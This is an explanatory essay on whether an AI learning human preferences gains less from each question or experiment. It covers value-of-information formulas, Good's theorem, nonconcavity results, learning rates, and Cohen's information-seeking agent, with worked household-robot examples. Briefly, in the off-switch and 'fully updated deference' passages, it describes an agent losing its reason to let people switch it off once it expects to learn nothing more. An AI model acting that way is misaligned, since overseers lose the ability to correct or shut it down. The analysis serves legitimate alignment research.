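# Does an AI gain less and less from experimenting to learn human preferences?

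## What an experiment on human preferences is and how its value is measured

An AI system that works for people has to find out what they want, since nobody can write down all of their preferences in advance. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often model such a system as an agent with several hypotheses about a person's preferences. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. It has to choose between learning more, such as by asking the person another question, and getting on with the job. An experiment is anything the agent does partly to learn what people want. Whether experiments become less valuable as the agent learns more depends on what that value is, and there is a standard way to calculate it.

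### Watching, asking, trying and intervening

Suppose a household robot cooks for one person and does not know whether she likes her curry hot or mild. It can watch whether she reaches for the chilli sauce at lunch. It can ask her, which is a kind of experiment called a query. It can try cooking the curry hot and see whether she finishes it. Or it can intervene, which means changing her circumstances so that her own choices reveal more about her preferences. For example, it might cook everything mild for a week and leave a jar of chilli flakes on the table.

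Inverse reinforcement learning formalises learning a person's preferences by watching them. The learner looks for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, that would explain the behaviour it has observed. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) credits the idea to Stuart Russell's work of 1998. The same paper proves that ideal environments for learning rewards exist in its interactive setting. An agent that intervenes is in effect trying to create such an environment.

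Working systems mix these methods. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft. After watching a player mark the outline of a foundation, it dug out the inside. Another time, it built the walls one block too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

### Putting a number on an answer

Suppose the robot has seen a few lunches and gives "she likes it hot" a prior, or probability before the next piece of evidence, of 0.7. It then asks her. People answer in a hurry, so the robot assumes that a reply matches the true preference 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the reply under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to one. If she replies "hot", the products are 0.7 × 0.8 =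 0.56 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. If she replies "mild", the probability that she likes it hot falls to about 0.37.

Let a curry to her taste be worth 10 and any other curry 0. Without asking, the robot does best to cook hot, with an expected value of 7. If it asks, it expects to hear "hot" 62% of the time, cook hot and earn 9.03 on average. The other 38% of the time it expects to hear "mild", cook mild and earn 6.32. The weighted average is 8. So the question improves the decision by 1, and that improvement is the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as

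VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where q is the question, y runs over the possible answers, b is the agent's current belief, b_y is its belief after answer y, and V is the expected value of the best action under a given belief.

A question also takes some of the person's time and patience. Subtracting a penalty c for this gives the question's net value, VoI(q) − c. Dong and colleagues' agent calculates the net value of each candidate question, asks the one with the highest, and stops when none is above zero. If c is 0.4, the curry question has a net value of 0.6, so the robot should ask it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can also change what the agent has permission to do. A reply cannot have positive information value unless it changes beliefs, permissions, or the value of later actions.

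These sums cover a single dinner. An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts consequences. It can be set by a last date or by discounting, which multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor γ, between 0 and 1. If the same answer will guide every dinner from now on, γ is 0.9 per dinner, and the robot gets no other evidence, the question is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A robot on its last day in the house should therefore ask far fewer questions than one that has just arrived.

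The formula compares asking with acting now, and acting is often an experiment too. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models a person who can correct the assistant after it acts. (The paper uses "value of information" for the whole expected value after the answer, and compares this with the value of acting in a later step.) Suppose the robot can serve the hot curry and cook again if the person complains, which reduces the value of the meal by 2. With a 30% chance of a complaint, serving the curry straight away is worth 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4. Asking first lowers the value by 0.4 and still leaves a 20% chance of the wrong dish, so it is worth 10 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.4 = 9.2. Asking is therefore no longer worthwhile when the robot can cook again, although it was when the first dish was final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues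 found the same pattern in a question-answering task, where their assistant often saw no benefit in asking over answering and waiting for a correction.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that getting free information before deciding never lowers an ideal agent's expected value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reviews the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

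The proof rests on a simple observation. An agent that acts without looking must pick one action to cover every possible result. An agent that looks first can pick a separate action for each result, and nothing stops it from picking the same one every time. So looking first is at least as good. Write f(j, k) for the value of action j in the cases where the experiment gives result k, weighted by the probability of those cases. Then

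Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k)

with equality exactly when some single action is best after every possible result. A free experiment can therefore be worthless, but its value cannot be negative.

Learning can do harm only if one of the theorem's conditions fails. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that a "free" experiment must use up no time or opportunities, as well as no money. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the experiment must leave the facts and the available actions unchanged. He gives the example of a film in which Lou Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it, and so uses it up. In the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader learns who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography, which spoils the novel. Skyrms also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes'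 rule and then choose the best action. The theorem does not guarantee that learning is harmless for an agent that expects to misread the answer or ignore its own conclusions.

Ahmed and Salow raise a stranger objection to Good's theorem. In their example, a clock has an unmarked dial and a single hand with 60 possible positions, and an observer can place the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so her evidence supports "even" when the truth is odd, and by the same reasoning "odd" when the truth is even. If she bets after looking, she picks the losing side. The example works only if she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received, since otherwise she could work out the position. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute this assumption, but argue that a supposed platitude should not depend on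 it. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem also fails to carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as those who hold a range of probabilities where Good assumes a single number.

For an assistant, a more ordinary problem probably matters more. The theorem calculates expected value from the agent's own probabilities, and Good's proof doesn't require them to be accurate. If the robot believes that replies are 80% reliable when they are really 40% reliable, it will expect the answer to help but will do worse by relying on it.

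### Learning something that changes nothing

Another common way to score an experiment is by expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects the experiment to move its beliefs. This score does not take decisions into account. michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, defines it as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) of later beliefs from present ones, and distinguishes it from uncertainty, since an agent can be very unsure and still expect to learn nothing. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained by fully settling a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

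After watching more lunches, the robot has a prior of 0.9 that she likes her curry hot. The same question, with the same 80% reliability, now has an expected gain of about 0.10 bits, but its value is zero because the robot will cook hot whatever she answers. Even if she replies "mild", the probability of "hot" falls only to 0.69.

Higher stakes also raise a question's value without changing how much information it yields. With the earlier prior of 0.7, the question yields about 0.24 bits whether a good dinner is worth 10 or 100, but its value rises from 1 to 10. Dong and colleagues varied the stakes in a version of the game 20 Questions, where a correct guess at an animal earned 1 and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14. The best-tuned version of a rival method, which asked questions until the model's stated confidence passed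 a fixed threshold, scored 11.49.

But a question can be worth asking even if its value on its own is zero. Suppose the person's slips are independent, so that a second reply is as informative as the first. Two replies of "mild" in a row would lower the probability of "hot" to 0.36, and the robot would change the menu. The two questions together are therefore worth 0.28 before costs, although the first alone is worth nothing. Once she has said "mild", the value of the next question rises to about 1.1, because her reply left the robot less sure. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both look only one step ahead, because exact planning over whole conversations would take too much computation. Such methods can stop too early in cases like this.

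Some evidence suggests that scoring questions by value helps in practice. On ADAPT, a set of household planning tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that their assistant reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than methods based on information gain. But a language model simulated the user, and the assistant used its value estimates to choose actions as well as questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from better questions.

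### The assistance game

Much of the work on such agents shares one model, the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set it out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and Laidlaw and colleagues also credit Fern and colleagues, who called it a hidden-goal problem. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on parameters, written θ, representing the person's preferences. Only the person observes θ, but both know the prior over it and see each other's actions. The robot has a reason to learn, and the person a reason to teach, only because both score better when the robot knows more about θ; there is no separate bonus for curiosity. An experiment is worth the net amount it adds to the shared reward. How much the robot can infer from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, because the same action means something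 different when the person is trying to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. The original definition also takes θ to be static, so the person wants the same things throughout the game.

### What "diminishing returns" can mean

The claim that experiments bring diminishing returns can mean that the next experiment is worth less than the last, that the agent runs experiments less often, or that it stops running them.

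Whether an agent keeps asking questions depends on the penalty for asking as well as the value of the answer. Suppose each question is worth half as much as the one before: 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the agent asks four questions and stops. With no penalty, it never has a reason to refuse the next one, by Good's theorem, although the value keeps shrinking. A falling number of questions also doesn't prove that questions have lost their value. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general-purpose reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort went up, and that these models were worse than the value-based assistant at judging whether another clarification would help. Stopping also matters in the off-switch game, a model of an agent deciding whether to let a person turn it off, because the agent's reason to defer is what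 it could still learn from the person's decision.

Which of these happens depends on what questions cost, whether preferences change, and who picks the questions. The halving example shows the effect of cost. An agent needs to learn a fixed preference only once, but if the woman's taste for chilli fades over the years, her old answers become outdated and a new question may be worth as much as the first. An agent that picks its own questions can ask the most valuable ones early, leaving less valuable ones for later, while an agent that has to take whatever evidence turns up may come across the most useful piece last.

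## One fixed preference and repeated questions at a price

Diminishing returns are easiest to study when the preference never changes and the agent can only repeat one question. Suppose the household robot brings a woman one hot drink a day. She always prefers tea or always prefers coffee, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 for tea. Whenever it asks, she names her favourite 80% of the time, and her errors are independent. A correct drink is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The robot asks all its questions on the first morning and never sees whether she finishes her cup, so her answers are its only evidence.

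### The first seven questions

If the robot doesn't ask, it serves tea and is right 60% of the time. Its starting odds are 3 to 2 for tea, and each reply multiplies the odds by four in favour of the drink she names. A single reply of "coffee" makes the odds 8 to 3 for coffee, so the robot should switch to coffee. After any number of replies, it should serve the drink she has named more often, or tea if there is a tie.

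| Questions asked | Chance of the correct drink | Added by the last question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | – |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.911 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.950 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.016 |

The third question adds twice as much as the second. The second reply changes the drink only if she first says "coffee" and then "tea", which happens 16% of the time. The robot then switches from a drink that is right with probability 0.4 to one that is right with probability 0.6, so the average gain is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. A third reply matters when the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time. Two conflicting replies cancel out, so the robot's chance of being right returns to its initial 0.6. The third reply raises that chance to 0.8, for an average gain of 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064.

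The same thing happens at every later tie, so the gains go up and down for as long as the robot keeps asking. But each pair of questions adds less than the pair before, because a tie becomes less likely. Questions two and three together add 0.096, four and five add 0.046, and six and seven add 0.025. The chance of a tie is 32% after two questions, 15% after four and 8% after six.

The prior determines how uneven the gains are. If the robot started at 0.5, every even-numbered question would be worthless, because it could only confirm the leading drink or make the drinks equally likely to be right. If it started at 0.65, the second and third questions would be worth the same.

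A robot that asks one question at a time could also wait to see whether there is a tie. If there is, its next question is worth 0.2 a day, exactly as much as the first. So learning has made ties less common without making a question less useful when there is one.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The second question adds little because one more reply seldom changes which drink the robot serves. Even the first reply can fail to change the drink if it carries very little information. Suppose the robot can ask only once, and the woman mumbles, so that her reply matches her preference with probability r, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. If r is 0.55, the robot should serve tea even when it hears "coffee", because its prior for tea is stronger than the reply. The reply is useful only when r exceeds 0.6, and its value is then r − 0.6 a day. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore adds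 nothing, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.2 a day.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave general conditions for this in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). The value of information is concave if each added unit is worth no more than the one before, which is the usual meaning of diminishing returns. Radner and Stiglitz showed that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. If more information is useful, the marginal value must rise at some point, so returns increase before they diminish.

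*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem and examines its conditions. The original version has finite numbers of possible states of the world and possible signals. The probability of each signal must change smoothly as information increases from zero. There must also be a best decision that ignores the signal when there is no information and changes continuously as information increases.

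A small increase in information changes both how likely each signal is in each state and which action is best after each signal. At zero information, the agent takes the same action after every signal, so changing the signals' probabilities has no effect on its payoff. Adjusting the action slightly has almost no effect either, because the action was already the best one. The marginal value of information at zero information is therefore zero.

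An agent may therefore buy either a lot of information or none. Suppose the robot will serve only one drink and can pay for clearer speech, up to 80% reliability, at a fixed price for each percentage point above 50. It should buy all 30 points if each costs less than 1/150 of the value of a correct drink, and none if each costs more. Buying only five points doesn't make sense at any price.

The theorem fails if the agent starts undecided. At a prior of 0.5, even a reply that is 51% reliable is worth 0.01 a day, because it breaks a tie. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, distinguish three kinds of agent and illustrate them with insurance. A "confident" agent is far enough from buying a policy that slightly worse news about the risk would not change the decision, so the news is worthless. An "undecided" agent is indifferent between buying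 and not buying, and gains in proportion to how much the news changes the agent's belief. A "flexible" agent already has a policy and adjusts the amount of cover slightly, gaining in proportion to the square of the change in belief. The robot with its prior of 0.6 is confident. It would be flexible if it were choosing how strong to brew the tea, because a small change in belief would then justify a small change in strength.

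The value of the first moments of watching also depends on how evidence arrives. Suppose the robot gets a steady stream of very noisy clues from watching the woman. In De Lara and Gossner's model of this, a typical change in belief is proportional to the square root of the watching time, so even a short time has a noticeable effect. The first moment of watching is worthless at the margin to a confident agent, but it has positive marginal value for a flexible one. If the robot is instead waiting for a rare, telling event, such as the woman pouring her tea down the sink, the first minute can be valuable even to a confident agent, because the chance of seeing the event grows in proportion to the watching time and seeing it would change the robot's choice of drink.

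De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition, independent of the decision, under which the marginal value of information starts at zero for everyone. The condition is that the average change in beliefs becomes negligible relative to the amount of information as that amount approaches zero. If it fails, a little information has positive marginal value for some decision.

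Chade and Schlee show that relabelling the units of information cannot remove the problem once the agent also has to pay a positive marginal cost for information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gets a different result by changing which experiments the agent can have. He measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and gives the agent the most useful experiment of each size. The value of information is then concave, and the first unit is always worth something.

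The tea example shows why. A reply that is 60% reliable carries about 0.028 bits and is worth nothing. A one-in-ten chance of a reply that is 80% reliable carries slightly less, about 0.027 bits, but is worth 0.02 a day. The agent therefore does better with an occasional clear answer than with an unclear one every time. Whitmeyer also considers the least useful experiment that provides a given amount of information. In that case, with finitely many actions, small amounts of information are worthless at almost every prior.

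A robot that can only repeat one question cannot choose like this. With a prior of 0.95 for tea, its first two questions would add nothing and the third would add 0.018. So, as with the curry, the robot could stop too early if it looked only one question ahead.

### How many questions a longer horizon justifies

To include the cost, let each question have a price c, measured in correct drinks, and let the robot serve the woman for T days. If V(n) is the chance of serving correctly after n questions, the robot should choose n to maximise

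T × V(n) − c × n

The price changes which questions are worth asking. Over 30 days at a price of 1 per question, the second question adds 0.96 drinks, which is less than its price. But the second and third together add 2.88 and cost 2, so the robot should ask three questions. If it checked only whether the next question added more than it cost, it would stop after one.

The table shows the best number of questions to ask at a price of 1 as the horizon grows. The robot again starts from a prior of 0.6.

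| Days of service | Questions worth asking | Chance of the correct drink | Extra correct drinks, after paying for the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.967 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.996 | 381 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.9996 | 3,971 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 0.99997 | 39,962 |

A horizon of 100,000 days is unrealistic for drinking tea, but the number of questions depends only on the ratio of horizon to price. A hundred days at a price of 0.001 also justifies 35 questions. Discounting works similarly, since a discount factor of 0.999 per day gives the future the same total weight as 1,000 undiscounted days.

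The total value of learning grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, since a better choice of drink helps every day, but the number of questions worth asking grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. The chance of an error after n questions falls roughly as 0.8 to the power n. Since 0.8 to the power 31 is about 0.001, after 31 more questions another question prevents about a thousandth as many errors per day, and the horizon must be about a thousand times longer for it to be worth asking. The exact increase in the table is a little smaller, from 7 to 35, because errors fall slightly faster than 0.8 to the power n.

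Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, derived the general version. They consider an agent with finitely many actions and possible states, who buys n independent observations at once. Let V* be the value of knowing the state for certain. For large n, they show that

V* − V(n) ≈ k × ρⁿ / √n

where k depends on the agent's prior and payoffs, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, depends only on the observations. With two possible states, L and H, it is

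ρ = min over t between 0 and 1 of Σ_x f(x | L)ᵗ × f(x | H)¹⁻ᵗ

Here f(x | L) is the probability of observation x in state L, and the sum becomes an integral if the observations are continuous. The more the two distributions overlap, the closer ρ is to 1 and the longer the agent takes to tell the states apart. For a two-way question with reliability r, the formula gives ρ = 2√(r(1 − r)), which is 0.6 at r = 0.9, 0.8 at r = 0.8, and about 0.98 at r = 0.6.

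The value of one more observation falls at the same rate, so at a low price p it is worth buying roughly log p / log ρ observations. Moscarini and Smith also give a more exact formula, which is off by at most one observation when the price is low enough.

A thousandfold longer horizon therefore justifies about 14 more questions if answers are 90% reliable, about 79 more if they are 70% reliable, and about 338 more if they are 60% reliable. At low prices, more reliable answers also reduce the total number of questions worth asking. Over 100,000 days at a price of 1, the robot should ask 35 questions if the answers are 80% reliable but only 17 if they are 90% reliable. A fall in the number of questions can therefore mean that each answer has become more informative.

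Moscarini and Smith also prove that the value of one more observation eventually falls with every observation. This result does not apply question by question to the tea example, because their proof excludes observations whose effects on the log-odds are all evenly spaced. Each of the woman's replies moves the log-odds by the same amount in one direction or the other, so ties keep occurring and the gains keep alternating. If some of her replies were firm and others hesitant, with effects that were not evenly spaced, exact ties would disappear and the gains would eventually fall steadily.

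The robot can save questions by asking one at a time and stopping when one drink is far enough ahead. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, the robot should wait for a lead about five replies larger, which takes about eight more questions on average. The number of questions still grows logarithmically with the horizon. Stopping rules for robots that ask questions use the same idea, but the calculation changes when an assistant is penalized for asking for help during a task.

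All of this depends on the woman's slips being independent. If she has misunderstood the question and gives the same wrong answer every time, the robot learns no more about what she wants from thirty replies than from one. Moscarini and Smith note that their analysis still applies to observations whose order does not matter, if the state is suitably redefined. For the robot, this could mean learning what the woman tends to say, which may differ from what she wants.

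### Options that are nearly tied

With more than two drinks, the hardest pair to tell apart determines how quickly the robot learns. Moscarini and Smith show that for large n, the shortfall from full information is approximately the chance that the true state is one of that pair, multiplied by the shortfall if the agent only had to choose between those two. Suppose the woman distinguishes tea from coffee with 80% reliability but names the right one of two black teas only 55% of the time. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, about 1,375 more questions are then worth asking, compared with 31 before. Adding ten drinks that she never confuses would change that number little.

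The decline is still exponential, though very slow, because a finite list of distinguishable states has a smallest gap between two states. Many preferences have no smallest gap. Suppose the robot chooses between two blends of tea, and it knows only that the difference in how much she enjoys them is between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. It learns by serving her samples of both, and each of her ratings has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

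After n rounds of tasting, the robot's mistakes about the order happen mostly when the difference is smaller than about 1/√n. The chance of such a small difference is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the loss from choosing wrongly in that case. The expected loss is the product of the two, so it is proportional to 1/n, or about 0.5/n a day in this example. It shrinks far more slowly than 0.8 to the power n.

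In *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification*, Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues (2021) studied the general problem of trying several options and then picking one. They measured how much value the final pick loses on average, assuming a prior that satisfies certain continuity conditions. The largest part of the loss comes from cases where the gap between the best option and another is smaller than √(log T / T), where T is the number of trials.

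Near ties make the horizon matter much more. If the loss after n rounds of tasting is 0.5/n a day, one more round saves about 0.5/n² a day, so the number of rounds worth running grows with the square root of the horizon. At a price of 1 per round, 5,000 days justify about 50 rounds and 5 million days justify about 1,580. A thousandfold increase in the horizon multiplies the number of rounds by about 32, whereas in the tea-or-coffee example it added about 30 rounds. The value of the next experiment still falls, but slowly enough that an agent with a long horizon should keep experimenting for much longer.

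Moscarini and Smith draw a similar contrast with a 1986 result by Enno Mammen for the worst case over all priors and payoffs. In that worst case, the gain from one more observation falls only as 1/n, because a different decision can be the worst case at each sample size n. For a single agent facing one fixed decision with finitely many possible states, the gain falls exponentially.

Near ties can take many questions to settle, but often little is at stake. After 50 rounds, the robot choosing between blends loses only about 0.01 a day on average. People who barely prefer one option probably also answer less reliably, so the questions that take longest to settle would tend to matter least. But options that are hard to tell apart can still differ greatly in value. The woman may be unable to tell regular from decaffeinated coffee by taste, even though one of them keeps her awake all night. The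 robot will learn very little by asking her which tastes better, but it could settle the matter in a few days by asking how she slept.

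## A learner with a finite amount to find out

The robot choosing between tea and coffee stopped asking because another answer wouldn't have helped enough to justify the question. Even if asking had no downside, an agent could learn only a finite amount about a fixed preference. This matters for safety because many researchers hope that an AI system's uncertainty about what people want will keep it careful.

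### Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent careful

The researcher Michael Cohen, posting as michaelcohen, argues that expected information gain explains better than uncertainty does why an agent unsure of its goal would act carefully until it knew more. (His post is dated March 2023, but the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* mentions it, so he probably wrote it in 2019.) An agent that expects to learn nothing more averages its candidate goals, weighted by their probabilities, and pursues the average as if it were certain of it.

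Suppose the household robot finds a box of old letters while tidying. Recycling the box is worth 1 because it makes the room neater, but there is a 10% chance that the woman treasures the letters, in which case recycling them is worth −5. On average, recycling is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so a robot that expects no further evidence recycles the box today. If the robot instead expects the woman to be home tomorrow and tell it whether she wants the letters, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, minus a little for the delay, so it waits, even though it is just as uncertain today as in the first case.

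The average can also favour caution when the robot expects to learn nothing more. If losing treasured letters would cost the woman 50, recycling the box has an expected value of 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, so the robot leaves it alone even if it never expects to hear from her. An agent that has finished learning may therefore still avoid actions that would be terrible if one of its hypotheses were true. But it loses the reason to wait or ask, including the reason to let people decide whether to switch it off. This problem is known as fully updated deference.

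Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that uncertainty about goals matters only while there is still something to learn. A different reader asked whether such an agent would need a deeper goal of discovering its own goal. A reply under michaelcohen's post explains why it wouldn't. The agent can imagine that one of the candidate goals was drawn at random and that it will be scored on that goal, so finding out which one was drawn helps it score well.

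Whether it matters that the agent stops learning depends on how much it knows by then. Cohen suggested that it would need to understand the true goal well, perhaps well enough to identify the best course of action. Shah thought that identifying the best course was too strict a requirement, because a household robot that cleans fairly regularly is fine even if it never works out the ideal schedule.

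### The entropy limit

The entropy of the agent's prior measures its uncertainty about a preference:

H = Σ p(θ) × log₂(1/p(θ))

Here θ is a possible preference and p(θ) is its prior probability. With 1,024 equally likely preferences, H is 10 bits, and ten error-free yes-or-no questions could identify the true preference by halving the list each time.

The expected gains from all future evidence cannot add up to more than H. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) includes a short proof. If θ is the true preference, each piece of evidence multiplies the probability that the agent gives θ by some factor. The product of these factors is the final probability divided by the starting one, p(θ), so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of that ratio. Since the final probability is at most 1, the sum is at most log₂(1/p(θ)).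 Averaging over all the preferences, weighted by the prior, turns the sum into the total expected gain and the upper limit into H.

If an agent has 10 bits to learn, it can take at most 100 steps that each have an expected gain of at least 0.1 bits, whether it asks, watches or tries things. If replies to a yes-or-no question are 80% reliable, each question yields at most 0.28 bits, so the agent needs at least 36 questions to learn all 10 bits.

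These figures are averages under the agent's own prior. An agent that meets misleading evidence may go through more than 100 such steps, although it should assign a probability of at most 10% to going through 1,000. The guarantee is weaker if one particular preference is true, because the limit is then divided by the prior probability of that preference. Here, that raises the maximum average from 100 steps to 102,400. This limit is usually far too pessimistic, but an agent that initially thinks the truth very unlikely can take much longer to learn it.

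The limit applies to the total, so the gains can come in any order. A robot that serves the woman only on workdays might learn almost nothing new for months, and then a great deal on its first Sunday. But if it keeps asking the same question and her errors are independent, the expected gain, calculated at the start, never rises from one question to the next, because earlier replies make later ones more predictable. In the tea-or-coffee example, the first three questions yield about 0.27, 0.18 and 0.13 bits, even though the third question is worth more than the second.

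A prior can also have infinite entropy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of an action that succeeds with an unknown probability, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n trials, the expected gain from another trial is roughly proportional to 1/n. These gains add up without limit, but very slowly, since running 100 times as many trials adds only about 3.3 bits. The agent can keep refining its estimate forever, but the value of doing so shrinks faster than the information gained. In the earlier example of two blends of tea, the saving from another round of tasting shrank in proportion to 1/n². Drift also removes the finite limit, by giving the agent new things to learn.

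### An agent that explores in proportion to what it expects to learn

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, an agent guided directly by expected information gain. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it rewards, which here range from 0 to 1 at each step. The paper isn't about human preferences, but the same mathematics would apply if the rewards reflected how pleased a person was. Inq's hypotheses are environments, which are rules for what observation and reward follow each action. Inq considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives higher prior probabilities to those with shorter programs, chosen so that the prior's entropy is finite.

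Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. Sometimes it follows an "expedition", a plan of m steps chosen to maximise expected information gain. At each step, its probability of following a particular m-step expedition is

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × G }

where G is the expected gain from the expedition, estimated when it began, and η is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. The first term is a cap that stops the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for two-step ones and 1/36 for three-step ones. Inq decides again at each step whether to continue, so it has at most a 1 in 144 chance of choosing both steps of a two-step expedition. For all three steps of a three-step expedition, the chance is at most 1 in 46,656. This may seem inefficient, but an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would keep giving up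 large amounts of reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if Inq starts with finite entropy, its probability of following each expedition and its total probability of exploring go to zero with probability 1. If the probability of following an m-step expedition exceeded some fixed δ > 0 infinitely often, the expected information gain from the expedition would be at least δ/η each time. Inq would complete the expedition with a probability of at least δᵐ, so it would gain at least δᵐ⁺¹/η on average, infinitely often. This is impossible with finite initial entropy.

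An agent that explores at random can do so less and less often without ever stopping. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 7 times in its first thousand steps and 14 times in its first million, and it never stops exploring. Earlier work had shown that no agent without random exploration can be sure of approaching the best possible performance in every computable environment. Inq does approach the best possible performance, measured by expected discounted reward from its current position.

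This result depends on a bounded horizon, so the agent must not become more and more far-sighted. A constant discount factor meets this condition. If the horizon kept growing, Inq might come to care about distant consequences faster than it could learn to predict them, and Cohen and colleagues suspect the result would then fail.

The prior must also include the true environment. Suppose the woman in the tea-or-coffee example has no favourite and names a drink at random, a possibility the robot's prior leaves out. Whenever the numbers of "tea" and "coffee" replies are equal, the robot is back at its prior of 0.6 and again expects 0.27 bits from the next question. This happens about 80 times on average over 10,000 questions, and it keeps happening however many more the robot asks. The entropy limit still holds, but only as an average under the robot's own prior, which gives a negligible probability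 to such an even mixture of replies, so we can't use it to predict what will happen in the real house.

This assumption is hard to meet for human preferences. In his comments on Cohen's post, Shah doubts that anyone can write down a set of candidate goals that is guaranteed to include the true one. He also doubts that an agent can be sure of interpreting people's behaviour correctly, because it has to assume how what they do relates to what they want. Cohen accepts that interpretation is difficult but is less convinced that it is prohibitively so.

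No computer could run the full version of Inq, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in simulated grids, where the agent had to find a square that dispensed rewards. On 10 × 10 grids it did about as well as two rival agents. On 20 × 20 grids it matched one of them and beat the other, which sometimes moved at random instead of visiting new squares. Exploring such a grid well mostly means visiting new squares, so the tests give little evidence about learning what people want.

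### How fast the gain fades

Cohen wrote in his post that the expected gain from what an agent actually does goes to zero "pretty fast". Shah pointed out that the theorem Cohen cited covers only the limit, not how fast the gain approaches it. Cohen replied that he believed the expected gains over all steps had a finite sum, which would make the gain o(1/t), meaning that t times the gain at step t goes to zero.

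A finite total doesn't guarantee that the gain multiplied by t goes to zero. For example, if the gain is 1/t bits at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and zero at every other step, the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1 bit. But the gain multiplied by t is 1 at each of those steps, so it doesn't go to zero. It would if the gain never rose from one step to the next, as with the expected gains from repeating the tea question. In general, an agent can still gain as much as 1/t bits at late steps, as long as those steps become rare enough.

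Cohen and colleagues take a similar step in their 2021 paper. They prove that the squares of an agent's exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum, and add that this "essentially means" an expected probability of o(1/√i) in episode i. That rate doesn't follow from the theorem. If the probability were 1/√i in episodes 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero in the others, the squares would have a finite sum, but the probability would not be o(1/√i). The theorem still guarantees that episodes with, say, at least a 10% chance of exploration eventually stop.

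The sum also counts only information that the agent collects. A robot that stops asking questions gains nothing from then on, however much it has left to learn.

### When very little information is worth a lot

A small expected gain in information can still justify a lot of caution. Suppose an action would bring a benefit of 2,000 but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of a billion. The entropy of this risk is only about 0.00002 bits. Without more information, the agent should go ahead, because the benefit is 2,000 and the expected loss is 1,000. A test that revealed whether the action was safe would let the agent avoid the loss and keep almost all of the benefit, so it would be worth about 1,000.

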